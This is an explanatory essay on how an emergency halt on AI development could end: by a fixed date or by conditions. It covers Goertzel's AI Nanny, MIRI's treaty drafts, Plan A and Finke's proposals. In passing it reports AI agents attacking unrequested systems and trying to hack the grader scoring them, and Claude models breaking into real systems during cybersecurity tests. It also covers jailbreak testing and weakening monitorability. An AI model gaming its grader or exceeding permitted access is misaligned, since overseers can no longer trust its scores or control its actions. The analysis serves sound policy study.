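# Fixed-date versus condition-based termination of an emergency AI mandate

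## What is an emergency AI mandate, and how can it end?

An emergency AI mandate is temporary, extraordinary authority to restrict the development of artificial intelligence. AI systems, or people who rely on them, enforce the restriction. Nobody holds such a mandate today. The idea comes from people who think that AI may soon become too dangerous to build and that ordinary law will move too slowly to stop it. Most of them do not want the restriction to last forever, and there are two main proposals for ending it. Under fixed-date termination, the mandate lapses on a calendar date unless someone validly extends it. Under condition-based termination, it lapses when someone judges that a stated condition holds, for instance that researchers have learned to control advanced AI, or that new institutions are ready to govern it.

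The *halt* is the restriction, a ban or a cap on training or developing more capable AI. The *holder* is whoever exercises the mandate, which could be a state, a coalition, a company, an international body or an AI system. The *restrained parties* are the states, companies and people whose AI work the mandate limits. *Successor institutions* are the bodies that would govern AI after the mandate ends. No such mandate has ever existed, so evidence about how one would end has to come from inexact analogies with emergency laws, foreign administrations, arms treaties and research moratoria.

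### Alignment, superintelligence and pivotal acts

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even once it is capable enough to override their objections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent failure involving its rival OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring their performance. The incident did little harm. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and that such a swarm might be only six to twelve months away.

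Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI whose reasoning and problem-solving abilities exceed those of humans. People can usually switch off and retrain a weaker system that misbehaves, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligent one. This danger motivates the idea of an "acute risk period", which starts when somebody becomes able to build such a system and ends when nobody can build one unsafely any longer.

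A pivotal act is an intervention that stops anyone from building dangerous AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His best-known illustration is an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. He meant it to show how drastic such an act would have to be, not as a plan. Because people can manufacture new chips, somebody has to keep watch for years to keep everyone from building dangerous AI for that long. The pivotal act then becomes a mandate with a duration rather than a single event. A halt also does not end the acute risk period by itself. It gives other people time to try to end it, and if they fail, the danger is still there when the halt ends.

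### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a clear example in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a machine that would protect humanity from its own technology "not forever, but just for a while". He wanted it to postpone the Singularity, a runaway burst of technological change under the control of minds far beyond ours.

His Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and offline. It would control a great many robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. Its builders would give it a set of goals and a strong inhibition against changing them. It would have to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, and help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It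 would avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Until then, the Nanny would hold the mandate and everyone else would be subject to its restraints.

Goertzel's case for building an AI Nanny has five premises, and only one of them gives a reason to limit its time in power. That premise is a value judgement that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. The other four are empirical: nobody can practicably halt technological advance, destruction is becoming cheaper and easier, humans are losing the ability to monitor it, and a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

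Goertzel gives no argument for the figure of 200 years. He calls it "somewhat arbitrary" and says he chose it for convenience of discussion, which is fair enough in a magazine article. But his replies to objectors show that the choice has large consequences. If researchers learn how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, humanity still waits another 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. If the problem is still unsolved after 200 years, people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with "a different, more sophisticated condition for ceding control". He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw in the scheme shortly after launch, when nobody can undo it.

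Goertzel's reply about the 20 years does not quite match the design. It treats the 200 years as a fixed term, but a mandate to cede control *within* 200 years sets only a latest date, so an earlier handover would satisfy it. If an early exit is available, somebody must judge whether the successor is good enough, and the mandate loses the simplicity of a fixed date. Developing the successor would also be difficult, because the Nanny has to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a more intelligent AI looks like a prime example. People would need to design, build and test that AI before the handover, while being monitored by a machine whose job includes stopping them.

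A year later, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) described a different ending, in which the Nanny would either forestall the Singularity forever or delay it until humanity more fully understands how to carry it out in a positive way. The second option depends on a condition, so the same proposal has appeared with both kinds of termination. *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum devoted to AI risk, lists a predetermined time, predetermined conditions and permanence as options.

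The entry also includes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully "friendly" AI. Goertzel had already called it "wholly implausible" that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a friendly AI that keeps improving itself. That does not answer their objection, which requires only the weaker claim that the two projects share most of their hard parts. If they are right, "alignment is solved" could hardly serve as the condition for ending a mandate held by an AI, because alignment would have to be largely solved before the mandate could safely begin. The objection is much weaker against a human holder who uses AI only for narrower jobs, such as sifting surveillance data.

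### Trigger, decider and default rule

The choice between a fixed date and a condition combines three decisions: what triggers the end of the mandate, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what happens if nobody decides.

An emergency AI mandate can end on a fixed date or when specified conditions are met. These conditions can be of several kinds, and a mandate can require more than one at once. For example, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Lifting it would require a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would stay in place if only one of these conditions were met. AI Safety Newsletter reprinted the statement when it had over 50,000 signatories.

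The signatories do not say who would declare that a consensus exists, what share of scientists would be enough, or whether public buy-in means an opinion poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum. The holder of the mandate is an obvious candidate to make that decision, but it may have its own reasons to stay in charge.

Much of a fixed date's appeal is that anyone can tell when it has arrived, but it doesn't remove the need to judge whether AI is still too dangerous to release from control. Fixed-date termination allows for valid extension, so whoever has the power to extend the mandate must make that judgment. Unlike a bare condition, a date does fix when they must make it.

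The default rule determines whether the mandate lapses or continues if nobody decides anything. Mandates with end dates usually lapse by default, while those with end conditions usually continue, so it is easy to mistake an argument about defaults for an argument about triggers. Two less common designs show the difference. In the first, a legislature must review the mandate every five years, and the halt continues unless a majority votes to end it. This is not fixed-date termination, because the mandate does not end automatically on the review date. In the second, the mandate lapses each December unless a panel of experts certifies that alignment remains unsolved. This design includes a condition but works as a fixed date, since the mandate ends on schedule unless the panel's finding extends it.

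If the vote is evenly split, the halt continues under the first design, where the legislature decides, but ends under the second, where the panel decides. Deadlock is likely because experts disagree about alignment and legislators disagree about most issues. A designer who has chosen the trigger but not the default, meaning what happens if no decision is reached, has therefore left much undecided.

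Goertzel's Nanny, proposed in 2011, has a clear trigger, the 200-year limit, and a clear default, the handover. It is less clear who decides. The Nanny would presumably keep the time and judge whether its proposed successor was more intelligent. Goertzel doesn't say who would choose to launch the Nanny again.

### Ending too early and ending too late

Any rule for ending the mandate can fail in two ways. It can lift restrictions while the original danger remains (*premature ending*), or keep them after they are no longer justified (*overstay*).

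| | Premature ending | Overstay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The main risk: the date arrives before anyone can manage the danger | Possible: researchers solve the problem early and the halt runs on |
| Condition | Possible: the decider wrongly finds, perhaps under pressure, that the condition holds | The main risk: the decider never finds that the condition holds |
| Who bears the cost | Everyone whom dangerous AI could harm, including people with no say in the decision | The restrained parties, people waiting for AI's benefits, and anyone living under the holder's enforcement |

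Ending the mandate too early may not return the world to where it was before the halt. Computing power that nobody is using for frontier training may build up during the halt, and this *compute overhang* could let the first developers to resume make a sudden jump. Rivals may also rush to develop the restricted technology once the limits lapse, or as soon as they expect them to. If the end date is published, every competitor will know when to be ready for this *restart race*.

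The harm done by a mandate that lasts too long depends heavily on what else its holder does in that time. Goertzel is relaxed about wasting 180 years because his Nanny would be abolishing disease and death in the meantime, so "we're not going to die in the interim". Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is even partly right, an unnecessary decade-long halt without the Nanny's medical work would lead to a great many avoidable deaths.

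Overstay seems the safer mistake when the mandate's holder is weak, because people can end an overlong halt next year but can't recall a superintelligence that has escaped control. This argument is much less convincing for a holder with the Nanny's powers, since a machine that watches everyone and controls the robots could make its overstay permanent too.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Its one request, printed in full in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools"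 for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted the tools to be available if needed, so the statement proposed no halt that would have to be ended.

A week later, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed ways to use the brake. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, until regulators have put in place measures that allow training to resume. This ending is condition-based, and it depends on regulation being ready rather than on alignment being solved. The group's longer Plan A and a draft treaty from MIRI describe endings in more detail.

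On September 12, Amodei published his essay, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis approved of the direction but noted that the details needed working through. None of these remarks included a limit on speed or an end date. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) therefore overstates the commitments when it describes the day as one on which industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves".

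Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first step. Amodei gave no date or condition for ending any of the steps, and he said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he was estimating how much time would be useful, not setting a date for the slowdown to end.

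There is an implied limit, though. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies' lead over China. On this view, the slowdown has to end when that lead runs out, regardless of the date or the state of alignment by then. Beijing had shown no interest in extending that time. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", and that the industry had yet to agree on what counts as "paced" development or how to check compliance.

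Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be permitted to police itself, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police, with a vague reference to future laws or regulations. The accord does not halt AI development or give anyone emergency authority.

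By November the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gave no condition for ending the halt.

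## What endings do existing proposals for an AI halt specify?

Proposals for an AI halt often come with a number, such as six months, 20 years or 2040, but none of these three is an expiry date. The six months were a minimum, the 20 years are a target for how long a ban must hold, and 2040 is the year in which a fictional scenario reaches superintelligence. The clearest exception is Finke's (2026) proposal, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, to let a halt lapse after five years unless its signatories agree otherwise.

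### Six months and 20 years

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Taken literally, the letter set a six-month minimum followed by an open-ended condition.

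More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. In July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI. When the six months ended in September, there was no pause to lift, so nobody had to work out how the two endings fitted together.

That same month, Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that campaigners who ask for a pause can't count on getting a short one. He wrote that some past moratoria on technology ended quickly, like the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while others became indefinite bans, like those on human cloning. Barnett was unsure about a brief AI pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good, because people now alive would lose the benefits of advanced AI and worldwide enforcement would have to become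 more and more intrusive as computing got cheaper.

This is a reasonable argument about the risk of a halt lasting too long, but it offers little help in designing one. Barnett's classification doesn't show whether the short moratoria ended because they had better exit rules or because the problems they addressed were easier.

In *Aim for conditional pauses* (2023), an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued that a pause should start when evaluations show that models have reached dangerous abilities, rather than immediately for everything above GPT-4. This condition reduces the risk of an unnecessary halt, but it does not determine when the halt ends. If an evaluation shows that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, its developer stops, but someone must still decide what evidence would let the developer resume.

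*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, has three phases: prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry, and develop a science of powerful AI that stays under human control. The 20 years are a performance target for the first phase, not a sunset clause. If they passed without the institutions or the science in place, a government would have no reason under the plan to lift the ban.

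### The MIRI draft and its missing clause

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 sets no fixed duration for its prohibition, only two conditions for ending it: scientific consensus and public buy-in. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at MIRI, proposed a treaty form for such a prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), slightly less than several 2025 models had already used. The coalition would also restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous.

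The halt is meant to persist until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record of solving alignment problems over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

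World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to concentrated power. The list does not include public buy-in, which is one of the two conditions in the Superintelligence Statement.

None of these conditions appears in the articles on revision, withdrawal and duration. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend it by consensus, and the council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place by refusing to agree. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. The council also convenes a review conference every three years to check that the agreement is achieving its purposes, but the halt does not lapse if the conference fails.

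The coalition's technical body could also end the halt in practice, while the treaty remained in force, by raising the training threshold far enough. It can change definitions and implementation methods, including those that govern training limits, subject to the council's veto. Scher and colleagues evidently want raising the threshold to be difficult, since they describe the agreement as resilient to short-term pressure to relax thresholds.

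The MIRI draft lists four conditions that an exit from the halt "may include" and provides a general power to amend, but nothing connects the two. No article obliges anyone to check whether the conditions hold, and no vote on lifting the halt is ever due. That is normal for a treaty, but it is rather little provision for ending an emergency mandate that might run for decades.

An earlier MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also has unlimited duration but divides the power to end the treaty differently. Amendments to its main body require every member state's acceptance, so any one country could block them, though a simple majority of a 15-member council could approve a higher training threshold. The November version makes a formal ending easier to negotiate but leaves the decision to two governments.

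Scher and colleagues explain that they set no date because alignment is probably hard, experts disagree about how hard, and it is difficult to be confident that a proposed solution works. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but say it might not be enough. They would therefore prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it later. They add that even if alignment were solved quickly, leaders would probably want years to address misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.

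Uncertainty about how long alignment will take is a good reason not to fix an end date in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving out who checks the conditions for ending the halt and how often. The option to shorten the halt later is also less useful than it seems, because both leading powers must want to use it at the same time.

A country can withdraw from the treaty if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, a phrase the drafters took from existing arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The country is still under the halt after it withdraws, because the remaining members may sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

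### Plan A, Plan S and the year 2040

The most detailed account of how a halt might end is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It presents its recommendation, known as Plan A, as a story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries strike a deal in 2029 and stop new training runs while they negotiate the rules. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together and by the same amount. They stop raising it around 2035. By then AI systems match the best human experts, and vast numbers of them work on alignment under heavy guard. The pause ends in 2040, and superintelligence follows.

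Plan A ends on conditions rather than a fixed date, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing. Humans hand over certain powers once they are "very certain that AIs are fully aligned", which the plan tentatively puts around 2040. The AIs must then meet a higher standard before anyone builds superintelligence, because a method that works for expert-level AI may fail for something far more intelligent. In the plan's story they meet it almost at once, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow. He would let the AIs take until 2100 if they reported needing that long.

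Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the plan with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to the published summary, the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo was not sure that even a decade would be enough. Larsen, another member of the team, gave a rough duration rather than a deadline, telling Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

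Plan A is therefore condition-based, and the halt continues by default. But it also expresses doubt that the halt can last as long as the rule allows. Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. The deal might collapse, as arms control agreements have. A government might build dangerous AI on hidden chips. Ordinary hardware might become powerful enough that inspectors could no longer track everyone able to train such a system. Computing power would also keep growing under the deal, so the plan calls for the destruction of new data centres if the deal breaks down. A negotiator who accepts all this will have a rough deadline in mind, and will be under pressure to find that the condition has been met by then.

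It is also unclear who would have to be "very certain" under Alexander's proposal. Presumably it would be the American and Chinese governments, but most of their evidence would come from the AIs whose trustworthiness is in question. The handover would also transfer extraordinary authority rather than abolish it. The restriction on AI development would end, but AIs would gain a new and possibly permanent power over human governments. Elected and party leaders would continue to make policy, while AIs would have the final say over such things as nuclear launches and attempted coups. Goertzel's Nanny was to end similarly, by ceding control to a better machine.

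Plan S, the rival to Plan A that the AI Futures Project also describes, would stop the development of more capable AI instead of steering it. The group prefers a version that halts development for at least three to five years, then moves slowly to expert-level AI and later to superintelligence, though people sometimes summarize Plan S as a permanent pause. Others who favour Plan S hope to gain more than 25 years. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. The scenario does not specify exactly when Plan S ends, and one author admitted to having "trailed off, ending ambiguously" when writing it up.

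The choice between the two plans depends mostly on how long a deal between rivals can last. If it is durable, there is little hurry, and the world can stop at today's level of AI and think. The parties to a fragile deal need to use the time well, and expert-level AIs might speed up alignment research enough to justify the danger of building them. Neither plan sets a calendar date for ending the halt, but they differ on how capable AI should be until then.

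### Finke's seven conditions

Finke observes that people who design AI agreements have naturally worked on the restrictions first and paid little attention to how the restrictions end. The paper assumes a cap on training compute, similar to MIRI's, that NATO members and China have signed but some weaker states have not. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so signatories comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. AI also keeps improving under the cap, because developers find better data and algorithms.

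Finke distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the cap, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement permanently. The cap is expected to rise gradually. This improves on the usual view of a halt as either on or off, because a small increase that proves unwise is much easier to survive than a complete release.

The paper surveys eight treaty regimes. Four deal with nuclear arms or defences against them: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty on warships, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. Some run for a term of years and most allow withdrawal, but none specifies an achievement that would end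 it. A clause that ended an AI halt once alignment was solved would therefore have no precedent among them.

Finke then judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper and opponents try to block it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition holds. *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out. *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from lifting the cap safely.

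Finke grades seven kinds of condition. The columns run from the most important criterion to the least:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
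| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the condition to be written later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and some are not firm, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the grades themselves. For an agreement with no relaxation condition, for example, precedent is graded medium in the table but low in the accompanying text.

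A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy partly because developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to scale up. Interested parties also know when to lobby. An absence of incidents is weak evidence because AI that behaves well under the cap may not do so above it. Someone who wants the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. If the condition is a global AI project and one state's membership is essential, that state can prolong the halt by staying out.

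*Preparedness* covers alignment research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or lost jobs. It is the only condition with high accuracy, so it should come first under Finke's ranking, but nobody yet knows how to specify it. The signatories could ask a council of experts whether the danger has fallen far enough, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by its answer. Finke sketches several more technical tests without recommending any of them. MIRI's four suggestions fall largely under preparedness, incidents and the global project, all of which have low grades for precedent.

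Finke recommends imposing the cap now and later setting the conditions for relaxing it. The model is the Vienna Convention, whose parties agreed to study the ozone problem before they accepted any binding limits. Finke's limits would instead apply from the first day, because AI moves too fast to wait. The agreement would run for five years, during which the signatories would set up a new organization to propose the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The signatories would have to accept the conditions, which should prevent rules that are too lax or too strict. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

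This is a sensible division of labour, since people will know more about alignment in five years than they do now. The weak point is the default rule, under which deadlock ends the halt even if the danger is as great as ever. A government that wants the cap gone can reject every condition the organization proposes, refuse the extension, and wait. Finke suggests that the agreement could require the consent of only some signatories, which would help against a minor holdout but not against the United States or China. There is also no provision for what happens if the two extra years run out.

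Individual signatories could leave much sooner. Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. The shorter notice period is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the signatories and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could still stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

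The four months have a much clearer basis than the five years, for which Finke offers no calculation. They also matter more than their place at the end of the recommendation suggests. Unlike MIRI's agreement, this one does not require a departing state to dismantle its chips, and the remaining states would have little reason to keep restraining themselves once a leading AI power had left. In practice, the halt might end four months after either the United States or China decided that events were extraordinary.

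### Trigger, judge and default

A few of the entries below are inferences, because several proposals leave the judge or the default rule unstated.

| Proposal | Trigger for ending | Who judges | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | At least six months, then confidence that the risks are manageable | Nobody in particular; laboratories and outside experts write the safety protocols | Unclear, since six months is only a minimum |
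| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | A stable international system and a science of controllable AI; 20 years is a target for the ban | No clear judge | The ban continues |
| Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Nobody in particular | The ban continues |
| MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous; four possible conditions | The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, by consensus | The halt continues |
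| Plan A (2026) | Near-certainty that AI is aligned; 2040 is the scenario's date | The American and Chinese governments, relying heavily on AI | The pause continues |
| Plan S (2026) | In the authors' favoured version, at least three to five years and a safe way forward | No clear judge | The halt probably continues |
| Finke | Five years, unless the signatories accept relaxation conditions or a two-year extension | The signatories, on proposals from a new organization | The agreement lapses |

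## Can "alignment is solved" be written as a test?

It doesn't take an elaborate test to find that alignment is unsolved today. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, writes that "alignment is not solved" in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A mandate that ends on a technical condition needs a test showing that alignment is solved, which lawyers can draft and rival governments will accept. The main candidates are expert consensus, a safety case, a mathematical guarantee, an interpretability milestone, resistance to adversarial testing, and a long run without incidents. Each could expose some unsafe systems, but none can yet show that it would be safe to build a system more capable than any the halt allows.

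### Expert consensus and safety cases

The simplest approach is to ask a council of experts. Finke sketches a question for them: how likely is AI to cause catastrophic harm over the next 25 years, with the agreement in place and without it? The halt would end once keeping it no longer made much difference to the answer. (Finke's sentence has this the wrong way round, so that the halt would end when it was doing the most good. That is surely a slip, but a similar slip in a treaty could be hard to undo.)

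A council can miss a danger that none of its members has thought of, and its answer depends heavily on what it is asked. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. He might therefore vote yes if the question were about existing models and no if it were about much stronger ones, which are the only ones that matter for ending a halt. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

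A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal way to regulate frontier AI is to set a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, and have outside assessors judge whether each company stays below it. They meant this example for pacing AI development, and it would be a poor standard for ending a halt. At a constant 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 11% over one year and 70% over ten. They also concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the scheme less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

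Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows roughly what such an argument looks like. The part on misaligned models rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, which Anthropic supports partly with its experience of earlier models. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which a critic could dispute indefinitely by thinking of new threats. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A company assessing a model it has already built can accept that limitation, but it is much more serious for governments deciding whether to let anyone build the next one.

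### Tests with a more definite result

Mathematical guarantees would be the easiest to check, because a suspicious government could run the proof checker on its own computers. Finke's representative example is a 2023 agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in which researchers extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned and then prove that it meets a stated safety requirement. The mandate might end once researchers can do this for AI systems that bring a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones.

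However, the checker can't determine whether the requirement was the right one. A proof that a system never outputs a recipe for nerve gas doesn't show that it won't manipulate its operators, and "does not harm humanity" is not a mathematical statement. Finke also notes that many AI developers consider provably safe AI intractable. If they are right, this condition amounts to a permanent ban.

Finke suggests a milestone for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers would reach it when they could explain all the outputs of a sufficiently capable model with a complete list of intelligible "features", the concepts the network computes with. An almost complete list would not be enough, because the unexplained part might contain the rare behaviour that people fear.

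The field has also moved away from trying to understand models fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. If a drafter had made full understanding the exit condition a few years ago, the halt would now depend on a research programme that two leading laboratories no longer prioritise.

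Adversarial testing means paying people to make a system misbehave. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which well-paid testers together spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system. None of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so whether the system passed would have depended on who was allowed to try.

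The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between one generation of models and the next. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. Even if a mandate required models to withstand a thousand hours of testing, or ten thousand, passing would not prove that no weakness remains. These tests also mostly cover misuse by people, and an AI that resists every hostile user might still pursue goals of its own.

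A test that requires a period without AI incidents needs a definition of "incident," even if it sounds more concrete than "alignment is solved." Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If malicious incidents count, a few criminals could keep the halt going forever. If they don't, lawyers will argue over whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer was responsible.

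A test that counts incidents also depends on someone finding them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some, and that a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but an inspector who had stopped in July would have certified too few incidents. Such searches may get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

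Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. If serious incidents occur at random and at a constant rate, ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 a year, or about one incident every three years.

### Accuracy, verifiability and cheating

Anyone with a strong interest in the result could try to distort these tests, in either direction.

| Test | To end the halt, a party could | To prolong the halt, a party could |
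|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Nominate optimists, or ask only about existing models | Nominate a few holdouts and insist on unanimity |
| Safety case | Choose a friendly assessor and leave out awkward hazards | Keep adding hazards for the developer to address |
| Mathematical guarantee | Weaken the requirement until a proof is possible | Demand a proof about the AI's effects on the whole world |
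| Interpretability milestone | Accept vague labels as explanations | Treat any unexplained remainder as a failure |
| Adversarial testing | Limit the testers' time, pay and access | Raise the prize until somebody succeeds |
| Incident-free run | Search less carefully, or blame the user | Provoke an incident, or exaggerate a minor one |

Finke observes that verifiability generally trades off against accuracy. The governments can't directly observe whether more capable AI would be safe, so they need a proxy, such as how many hours a system withstood attack or how many years passed without an accident. Defining the proxy more precisely in a treaty makes it easier for a rival to check, but also easier for a developer to satisfy without making AI safer. An expert panel can notice when that has happened, but then the result depends on the panel's opinion. Even with a precise definition, the governments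 may disagree, because each must also trust the other's evidence.

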